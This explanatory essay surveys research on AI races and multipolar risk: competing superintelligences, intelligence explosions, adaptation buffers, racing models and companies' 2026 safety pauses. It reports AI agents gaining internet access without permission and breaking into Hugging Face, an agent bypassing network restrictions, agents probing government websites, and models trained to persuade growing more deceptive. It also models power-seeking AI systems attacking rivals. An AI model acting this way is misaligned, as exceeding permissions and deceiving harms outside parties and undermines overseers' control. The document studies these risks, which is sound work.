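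Trivedi and colleagues blame the usual way of developing AI, which they call solipsistic because it treats the rest of the world as fixed. Developers train a model on existing data and test it on questions that don't change in response to its answers. After release, people and other AI systems adapt to what the model does. The more it exploits a pattern in its data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the pattern disappears. A reservation system might do very well in a test based on last year's bookings but badly once its rivals copy it.

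Predicting everyone's reactions would not fully solve this. A forecast can change what people do. For example, voters may turn out for a candidate because they heard that the candidate would lose. The largest effects may also come from new situations that are absent from the training data. Even a correct prediction would not give an AI company the right to decide for everyone, and people who had no say in an arrangement may resist it or find ways around it.

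Competition could correct these failures, since customers may abandon agents that cheat and governments may ban them, but Trivedi and colleagues argue that it produces cooperation only under certain conditions. The parties must meet repeatedly, recognise one another and be able to punish cheats, all before the damage becomes too great. Markets also need low transaction costs, clear rights and limited harm to outsiders, and AI bargaining would supply only the first of these.

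The prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters whether agents can be identified. An agent that cheats a cautious partner gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the partner never trusts it again, both race from then on, and the agent gets 1 instead of 3 in each later round. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of another round is always below one half. But if the agent can return under a new name and find another trusting partner, it can gain 2 each time. Trivedi and colleagues note that AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and that companies can retrain them or hide behind other firms. They mention an experiment in which competition between groups led language models to cooperate, but those agents met repeatedly, could identify one another and played by fixed rules.

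None of this makes a single powerful AI the better choice. Trivedi and colleagues point out that it would also have to deal with people and institutions that react to it, and would have no rival to catch its mistakes. They propose instead to test AI systems against opponents that learn and adapt, build rules for reputation and bargaining into the places where agents meet, and measure whether people keep the skills they need to overrule their AI. Their position paper relies largely on theory and other researchers' experiments, so it gives little idea of how much these measures would achieve. Someone would also have to introduce the measures. A marketplace could require every agent to have a lasting identity, but if honest users don't insist on it, agents that profit from anonymity will trade elsewhere.

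## How widely will powerful AI spread, and does the spread favour attackers or defenders?

Rules for a marketplace of AI agents would achieve little if one agent, or the company behind it, became powerful enough to ignore them. All four views of the danger depend on how widely powerful AI will spread and whether its spread will help attackers or defenders more.

### Would several superintelligences be safer than one?

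In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many superintelligences will survive if AI systems that seek power compete with one another. They tentatively prefer a world with several. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is only a 10 per cent chance that it shares those values, but if a hundred systems survive, about ten of them will. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition of AI systems, as small states do in international politics.

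The example assumes that each system's chance of being friendly is independent of the others'. If every developer used the same faulty training method, all hundred systems could turn out hostile. The example also assumes that the ten friendly systems could protect people from the other ninety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between superintelligences could kill human bystanders, and that if such wars were likely enough, humanity might be safer gambling on one system.

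Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's reasoning seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which a hundred actors were far more dangerous than ten. That calculation counted each additional actor only as a possible source of catastrophe, while they also count each one as a possible protector. More actors make the world safer only if protectors can stop attackers in time.

### When a lead is enough to win

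The basic model in *The Polarity Problem* has two AI systems. The leader tries to disable its rival as soon as it can, and the rival tries to finish a defence first. The leader has a head start of *L* days, an attack takes *A* days to plan and carry out, and a defence takes *D* days. The attack comes *A* days after the leader can begin, and the defence is ready after *L* + *D* days, so the leader wins if *A* is less than *L* + *D*.

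If the leading system is 60 days ahead of its rival, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the leader can attack on day 6, but the rival's defence would not be ready until day 63. If the lead is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the rival's defence is ready on day 18, before the leader can attack, and both systems survive. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow each figure to vary by a few days, the leader's chance of winning is almost 100 per cent in the first case and about 0.3 per cent in the second. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins however small its lead.

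A shortage of computing power can save the rival, because it slows attack and defence without lengthening the lead. If the leader is 51 days ahead, an attack takes 100 days and a defence takes 50, the attack comes on day 100, one day before the rival's defence is ready. If the shortage makes both take 50% longer, the attack comes on day 150, but the defence is ready on day 126.

How fast the systems develop makes no difference in this model, provided the speed is the same for both, because slower development delays attack and defence equally. Bostrom thought speed did matter. In his example, each project progresses fairly slowly for nine months and then very fast for three, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader therefore becomes superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the fast stage.

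The two accounts differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a finished defence always works. They agree that their result would no longer hold if the more capable system were more likely to win. The speed of capability growth would then matter a great deal. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

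A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If its rivals can lower the value of a failed attack to −100, for instance by refusing to trade afterwards, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If failure is no worse than peace, the leader will attack if it thinks it has any chance of success.

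More rivals also make an attack less attractive. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of defeating each rival, and these chances are independent, it has a 59 per cent chance of defeating all five rivals and a 35 per cent chance of defeating all ten. A system that isn't sure it is the leader has another reason for caution, because another system may strike while it is preparing to attack.

But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that adding AI projects to shorten the leader's head start makes it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AI, and harder to detect and disable such systems before they escape control.

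The models also assume that the systems cannot settle their differences by bargaining, since each has reason to lie about its strength and the leader could break any deal by attacking later. Large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep the deal. The models apply less directly to states, which have other ways to deter an attack. For example, a country with nuclear weapons could retaliate even after losing a contest between AI systems.

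### How automated research could widen a lead

Leads could grow much faster if AI took over the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more and better research. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression of years of progress into months or less. Better software could improve research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of construction and manufacturing.

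Part of the loop already exists. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches the best human researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's current computers could do the work of at least millions of such researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

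Research usually gets harder as people exhaust the easy ideas. Economists use the returns to research effort, *r*, to compare this increasing difficulty with the growth of the AI workforce. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the difficulty, and gradually slows if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else held progress back, AI would be improving ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

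These estimates are for a world where AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead examines the feedback loop as it works now, adding together two effects of better algorithms. The direct effect is that today's ideas make the next ones easier or harder to find. The indirect effect is that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find further improvements.

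Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.4 per cent. It also makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the pace by 1.5 per cent. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75, and the total is 1.15. A total above 1 means progress accelerates without extra people or computers. If each 1 per cent of capability raised the pace by only 1 per cent, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow.

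The paper estimates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since companies introduced coding agents, the actual gain per point has been around 9 per cent. That gain has been increasing, but it still seems too small to sustain the acceleration. Both figures are rough, and the 9 per cent is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers.

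Several other obstacles could keep the loop weak. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if experiments must grow with the models, a shortage of chips could prevent an explosion however many AI researchers there are. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on this mixed. Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more.

### Acceleration does not guarantee a winner

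Even an intelligence explosion might not leave one developer in charge, because its rivals may be accelerating too. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that one project could become dominant even if AI improves gradually. It also discusses the objection that such a project would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined.

The leader's advantage, measured in time, may even shrink. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a hypothetical leading project that makes only 10 per cent of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. When public research speeds up, the leader and its rivals both advance faster, so the gap between them stays about the same size but takes less time to cross. If shared progress becomes ten times faster, a rival that is a year behind needs only about five weeks to reach the leader's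 present position.

That helps the rival only if attacks do not speed up as well. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, dividing the lead, the attack time and the defence time all by ten does not change who wins. A five-week lead would still be decisive if an attack took one week.

Much also depends on secrecy. A laboratory that kept its automated researchers and their discoveries to itself would lose the shared progress that helps both it and its rivals, but its rivals would lose the benefit of its work. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their new systems internally first, so much automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. They think a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyber operations, and that rivals might threaten or attack it to prevent this.

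Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a multipolar outcome is more likely. He expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns, hardware to limit growth and the gaps between competitors to stay narrow. Diminishing returns would matter most, because a leader far more intelligent than its rivals might then be only slightly better at defeating them.

A lead could also become permanent without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies. The leader has better AI, uses it more widely and has more hardware. On its own, each gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. But wide use can generate experience that improves the leader's AI, and better AI encourages wider use. The leader can also spend its extra income on more hardware.

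Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own. If each gap also adds 20 per cent of its own size to the other every year, equal gaps stay the same. With stronger feedback, even a small lead keeps growing. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the leader starts six months ahead, and this kind of feedback gives it lasting dominance even though AI does not improve itself. In another, rapid copying and a severe hardware shortage bring the two economies back to parity.

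Nobody knows how strong these feedbacks are. Sytsma tried values from zero to one because there was no earlier technology to base an estimate on. The simulations therefore show that permanent dominance is possible but give little idea of how likely it is. They also assume that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners can control it. In the simulations, the follower does better if it responds early, but its response usually makes little difference once an intelligence explosion has begun.

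### Many users, few suppliers

According to Chatham House, the United States and China still have most of the research, investment, computing power and talent in AI, and large American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. Smaller countries have trouble catching up partly because they lack access to capital and advanced hardware.

Chatham House thinks this could change. Governments increasingly fear depending on foreign AI, and military spending is supporting new developers in places such as Ukraine, South Korea and the European Union. If investors lost confidence in expensive frontier models, companies might turn to cheaper open ones. These are projections from recent trends, and some of those trends could have the opposite effect. For example, governments that see AI as vital to their security may rescue the largest companies when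 investors withdraw.

AI models spread faster than the hardware they run on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, in an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. If that gap persists, a better model alone will not keep a developer ahead for long. An advantage in computing power may last much longer, because a company can download a rival's open model in an afternoon but needs years to build a large data centre.

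A country can have thousands of AI users and still depend on very few suppliers. Economists calculate the effective number of suppliers by squaring each supplier's market share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. If three companies supply AI to 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a country's hospitals, the squares add up to 0.38 and the effective number is about 2.6, however many hospitals there are. If all three companies rent their computers from one cloud provider, the hospitals effectively have a single supplier of computing power.

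Such a country is less multipolar than it looks, because its AI systems could fail together and the supplier, or the government that regulates it, can cut off everyone at once. Open-weight models reduce this second danger, since a hospital can keep running a model it has already downloaded as long as it has its own computers or can rent them elsewhere.

### The time defenders have

Whether attackers or defenders gain from the spread of a capability depends partly on how much warning defenders get. In 2025, AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available. During this time only a few developers have the capability, and everyone else can prepare.

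Suppose a new frontier model can find a kind of software flaw that earlier models missed, and an open-weight model can do the same four months later. A hospital that needs six months to repair its systems is exposed for two months. If it spends the first month deciding whether the danger is real, it is exposed for three.

Developers can give defenders more time through staged access, which means letting software makers and operators of important systems use a model before the public can. If a company gives them the model two months before its general release, and open-weight developers take four months after the release to match it, defenders have a buffer of six months instead of four. The following example uses invented repair times to show the effect.

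| Defender | Time needed for repairs | Time exposed with a 4-month buffer | Time exposed with a 6-month buffer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large bank | 2 months | None | None |
| Hospital | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| Small water company | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |

Two extra months protect the hospital completely, help the water company much less, and make no difference to the bank, which was already safe. Staged access therefore helps most when defenders are only slightly too slow, while the slowest defenders need money and staff.

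The benefit also depends on what rivals do. If open-weight developers reach the same capability through their own research, delaying one company's release does not slow them. The buffer stays at four months, although defenders with early access can use all of it. Thieves could end the buffer at once by stealing the model's weights. Someone also has to choose which defenders get access first, and Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged access to the most capable systems could use them against existing institutions.

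A buffer that starts with a model's release does not protect against accidents inside a laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe an incident involving about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately. The agents communicated with one another, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Limits on who could buy or download the models would not have prevented this.

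### Attack and defence in computing and biology

Many researchers think that attackers have the advantage in computer security when both sides spend little, but that defenders may gain it as spending rises. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain this using the search for software flaws, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed.

A program might have ten flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. If the attacker and the defender each find one at random, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding a flaw the defender has not repaired. If each finds five, the attacker's chance rises above 99 per cent, because the defence holds only if both find exactly the same five. If each finds nine, the chance is 90 per cent again. It falls to zero only when the defender finds and repairs all ten.

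If AI eventually finds nearly every software flaw, defenders could end up much safer, as Narayanan and Kapoor's history of software testing suggests. But attacks could become easier for some time before that. Updates also introduce new flaws, and many organisations install fixes late, so attackers can still exploit a flaw in customers' systems after the software maker has fixed it.

Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other more easily in computing than in biology, because the contest there is mostly digital and AI can speed up both sides. AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. A buffer of a few months could be long enough to repair software but far too short to build vaccine factories.

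Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a biological attacker would still need practical skill. Restricting models therefore matters much more if AI can teach that skill than if it only supplies information people could find elsewhere.

### What would settle the two questions

AI companies already have much of the evidence on whether one of them could pull decisively ahead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If the productivity gain from each step in capability rose from 9 per cent to well above 15 per cent, self-sustaining acceleration would become much more plausible.

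Evidence about acceleration would still have to be combined with evidence about rivals. A multipolar outcome would look likelier if rivals kept matching the leader's best systems within a few months, including those the leader used only internally. It would look less likely if the leader's advantage kept growing in both months and capability, especially if the leader also had most of the computing power. For economic dominance, Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly each side puts AI to use, how much it invests in hardware and how much wider use improves its models.

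Whether defenders can keep up in computer security depends on the buffer before open-weight models catch up with the frontier, and on how long organisations take to install fixes. An average lag of four months may be misleading, because open-weight models could be closer to the frontier in hacking than in other skills, or further behind. Researchers could measure the lag in hacking by giving open and closed models the same tasks, then compare it with how long hospitals, water companies and large technology firms take to install fixes. A fall in successful attacks after AI tools became widely available would support the optimists, unless attackers had moved to targets that nobody was monitoring.

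In biology, researchers can randomly assign novices to do harmless laboratory work with either AI or ordinary internet access, and compare how many succeed. If many more succeed with AI, that would suggest it teaches practical skill. A small difference would be reassuring about the models tested, but less so about later models or about trained biologists using AI. Volunteers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker, who could practise for years.

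## Does competition make developers take more risk?

How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on how long developers test an AI model before releasing it. In the payoff table for developers A and B, each could choose only caution or racing, and the rivalry pushed both into racing. Real developers can give up a little safety or a lot. Several models of this choice predict how much they would give up, and experiments and recent events give some indication of whether the predictions are right.

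### How much safety would a racing team give up?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and *μ*, and every value in that range is equally likely.
- *μ* is the highest possible capability. When it is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
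- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

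Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, or 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. But a disaster is now 0.01 more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, and the other team has the same reason to cut safety. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's chance of winning is the same as when both were safer.

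In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
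| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity always makes disaster more likely in the model, because losing is worse for each team. Adding teams usually does too, but it can make disaster less likely when skill matters a lot (a high *μ*) and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak, so if *μ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams but only 1.3 per cent with five.

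When every team's capability is public, the danger is different, because the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, since at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If the two teams are tied, the winner takes no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the safer case of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. Companies now publish their models' test results, so each has a better idea of how close its rivals are.

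The model assumes that safety precautions slow a team down and that the first team to finish wins everything, so it can't show whether either is true of real companies. It also has no customers, courts or regulators, and each team chooses its safety level only once.

### What later models change

Research involves luck, so the most capable team may lose. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the 2013 model through a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how reliably a lead in performance results in a win. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when it is 20.

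When states learn each other's capability, they compete less if they are far apart in capability, but cut safety sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, so the race is usually safer when this information is public than when it is private. They also find that the race is more dangerous if the losing state's work can cause a disaster too.

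*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by 6 per cent, and that safety research advances at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 4 per cent a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, profits grow by about 2 per cent. The firms will race if the yearly risk from getting ahead of safety research is below 2 per cent, because the extra growth then outweighs the danger for them.

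Above 2 per cent, both firms prefer to hold back, and the threat of a race can keep them from racing. But between 2 and 5 per cent, a race is also stable once it has begun, because a firm that slows down alone loses half of its 10 per cent growth. Above 5 per cent, a permanent race is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing at least briefly, even if its rival never does. Self-interested firms may therefore restrain themselves if they believe the danger is great enough and close enough to threaten their own profits.

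Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge increased the danger, but the teams in that 2013 model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can use that information only to cut safety. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to detect cheating.

The number of developers still matters in newer models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects to lose more than it gains from achieving AGI. Consolidation can improve outcomes in some of the environments studied, which supports part of the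 case for keeping AI in few hands.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons laboratories race. One is that a laboratory that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too. The other is that speeding up improves its chance of winning the market. Gan applies this distinction to a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

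| Three laboratories | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Race for the market | 18 months | 75% |
| Choose separately, but speed brings no advantage in the market | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

With two laboratories racing, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent, and with four it is 81 per cent. Safety requirements help less than they seem to, because laboratories offset them. If every laboratory had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, each would raise the share it uses to make AI more capable from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54 per cent.

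The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't forecasts. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed, and therefore assumes a race and tries to explain it. The share of the danger due to competition for the market also depends on the order of the calculation. This competition accounts for 91 per cent of the difference between the race and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 per cent if Gan first makes each laboratory bear the full danger of its own research.

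*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead firms to release AI too early if the first to release gains an advantage, or to wait too long so that they can learn from their rivals' experience. A race is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### What experiments and games show

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested some of this reasoning on 338 people competing in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

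Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. Yet players facing 90 per cent chose the unsafe option about as often as players facing 60 per cent. Players' results on a separate test of attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

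Every player had a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have behaved without one. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, as it does in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier mathematical model of an AI race. The possibility of a disaster that ruins everyone might make players more careful, because more is at stake, or less careful, because they can't prevent it on their own.

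People playing companies and governments in simulations often race too. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants played states such as the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. Those running companies generally started to race. They told governments how much they valued safety but often gave it low priority in their own projects.

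Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. Companies usually sided with their home government, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Players rarely cooperated unless a government imposed it, for instance by taking over the companies or forming a partnership with them, and deception was common even then.

This evidence is about players, and it comes from what the game's three senior facilitators remembered when an independent interviewer questioned them. The game deliberately puts people in a race, partly to make them aware of catastrophic risk. Players acting as chief executives also have no employees who might resign or customers who might sue. The game is therefore more useful for finding ways a race could go wrong than for estimating how often real companies would behave like this.

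Competition can also change how an AI system behaves after its developers have made their choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election campaign messages and social media posts, and other language models, playing customers, voters and readers, chose between them. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals.

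| What the models competed for | Gain in success | Change in behaviour |
|---|---:|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attention on social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models became less truthful despite instructions to stick to the facts. The percentages are increases relative to the original models' behaviour, so even the largest could mean few false posts if such posts were rare to begin with. Real customers may notice deception that simulated ones miss, and they can refuse to buy again. A monopolist that trained its model to sell as much as possible might get similar results. The experiment mainly shows the danger of rewarding a model for persuading people. Competition matters if it makes companies more willing to train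 models this way, or makes them lose business when they don't.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' behavior is better evidence about companies, though it's harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also introduced published safety plans and risk reports, so it didn't weaken every commitment.

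OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

Both policies resemble the leader's choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a smaller lead means less safety. A developer may keep going out of concern about its rivals rather than greed, if it believes they are careless and that stopping would put a more dangerous company in front. In the model this counts as enmity, because the developer considers a rival's success much worse than its own, and it has the same effect on safety as commercial ambition. If every laboratory believes it is more careful than its rivals, all of them can sincerely have this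 reason to continue.

A change in a written policy doesn't prove that a company took more risk afterwards. Anthropic might have broken the old promise, or it might pause under the new policy even though it doesn't have to. Later in 2026, both companies held back some of their work.

### Companies that paused alone

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its own systems. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

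In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do.

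Anthropic's longest delay, by contrast, came from its decision that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could yet provide. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not begin pre-training its next top model until January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay.

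The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers, where the weights would be harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

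These decisions show that a company in a race may slow down by itself, which few of the models rule out. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* usually take some safety precautions, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms may hold back if they see enough danger. The incidents at OpenAI could have had this effect by making a serious accident seem more likely. Comparing what the companies lost by pausing with what they might have lost by continuing helps show whether the pauses are consistent with a race.

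Liability gave OpenAI a reason to stop that the 2013 model doesn't include. A company whose agents break into somebody else's computers may have to compensate the owner and answer to investigators. The company responsible faces these consequences even if its rivals take similar risks and are luckier. But liability works best when the damage is limited and the victim can sue. A company can't pay damages greater than everything it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court left to hear the case. Legal risk can therefore explain why a company would pause after a break-in, but it doesn't show that companies would be as careful about the worst dangers.

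Concern for reputation can also make developers more cautious. A business is unlikely to give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent is known for ignoring restrictions, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have protected OpenAI's sales. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and a reputation for caution may appeal to some investors and customers. UA.News also reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, are suspicious of the company, which he accused in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. Even if they are right, a real delay has a downside for Anthropic, and six weeks of extra security work are useful.

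A short delay may only slightly reduce a developer's chance of winning the market, though. In Gan's model, three equally advanced laboratories each have a 33 per cent chance. If one falls six weeks behind, its chance drops to about 31 per cent, and if it falls a year behind, to 17 per cent. Gan assumes how strong the competition is, but six weeks make little difference even though the model was built to produce a fast race. A developer that was comfortably ahead would lose still less, and one that wasn't could use the time to learn from its rivals' mistakes, as in Choi and colleagues' model.

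One laboratory's pause also improves everyone's safety much less than a rule for all laboratories would. Rivals may slow down a little, or they may speed up because the pause has improved their chances. In Gan's model, their response to slight restraint depends on the size of the market prize relative to what each laboratory would be worth without it. The others slow down if the prize is more than three times that value when there are three laboratories, or more than eight times when there are four. Rivals in a crowded industry are therefore less likely to follow one laboratory's example.

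Rivals can also see that a company hasn't released a model, but they can't easily see how much internal research continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a rival that suspects hidden progress has more reason to race. A much longer pause would be harder to reconcile with strong competitive pressure, especially if the company had a narrow lead, no recent accident and rivals that kept going. Anthropic's delay is not yet such a case. It was only just beginning in early December 2026, and although Amodei said no incident had caused it, UA.News reports that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had behaved unexpectedly, including by hacking government websites.

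### Why competition made flying safer

Airlines and aircraft makers compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. In *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?*, Arnold Barnett (2020) calculated that the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017.

Competition among airlines grew over the same decades, particularly after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. Better technology and stricter regulation also made flying safer, so the improvement wasn't all due to competition, but competition clearly didn't prevent it.

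Aviation companies have unusually good reasons to be careful. A crash is impossible to hide, it kills the airline's own customers, and investigators publish what went wrong. Passengers can switch to another airline, and regulators can ground an aircraft. A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified it, so skimping on safety doesn't necessarily get the aircraft to market sooner.

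Will Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, interviewed experts about how the aviation industry was adopting AI. He found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top, partly because of extensive safety regulation.

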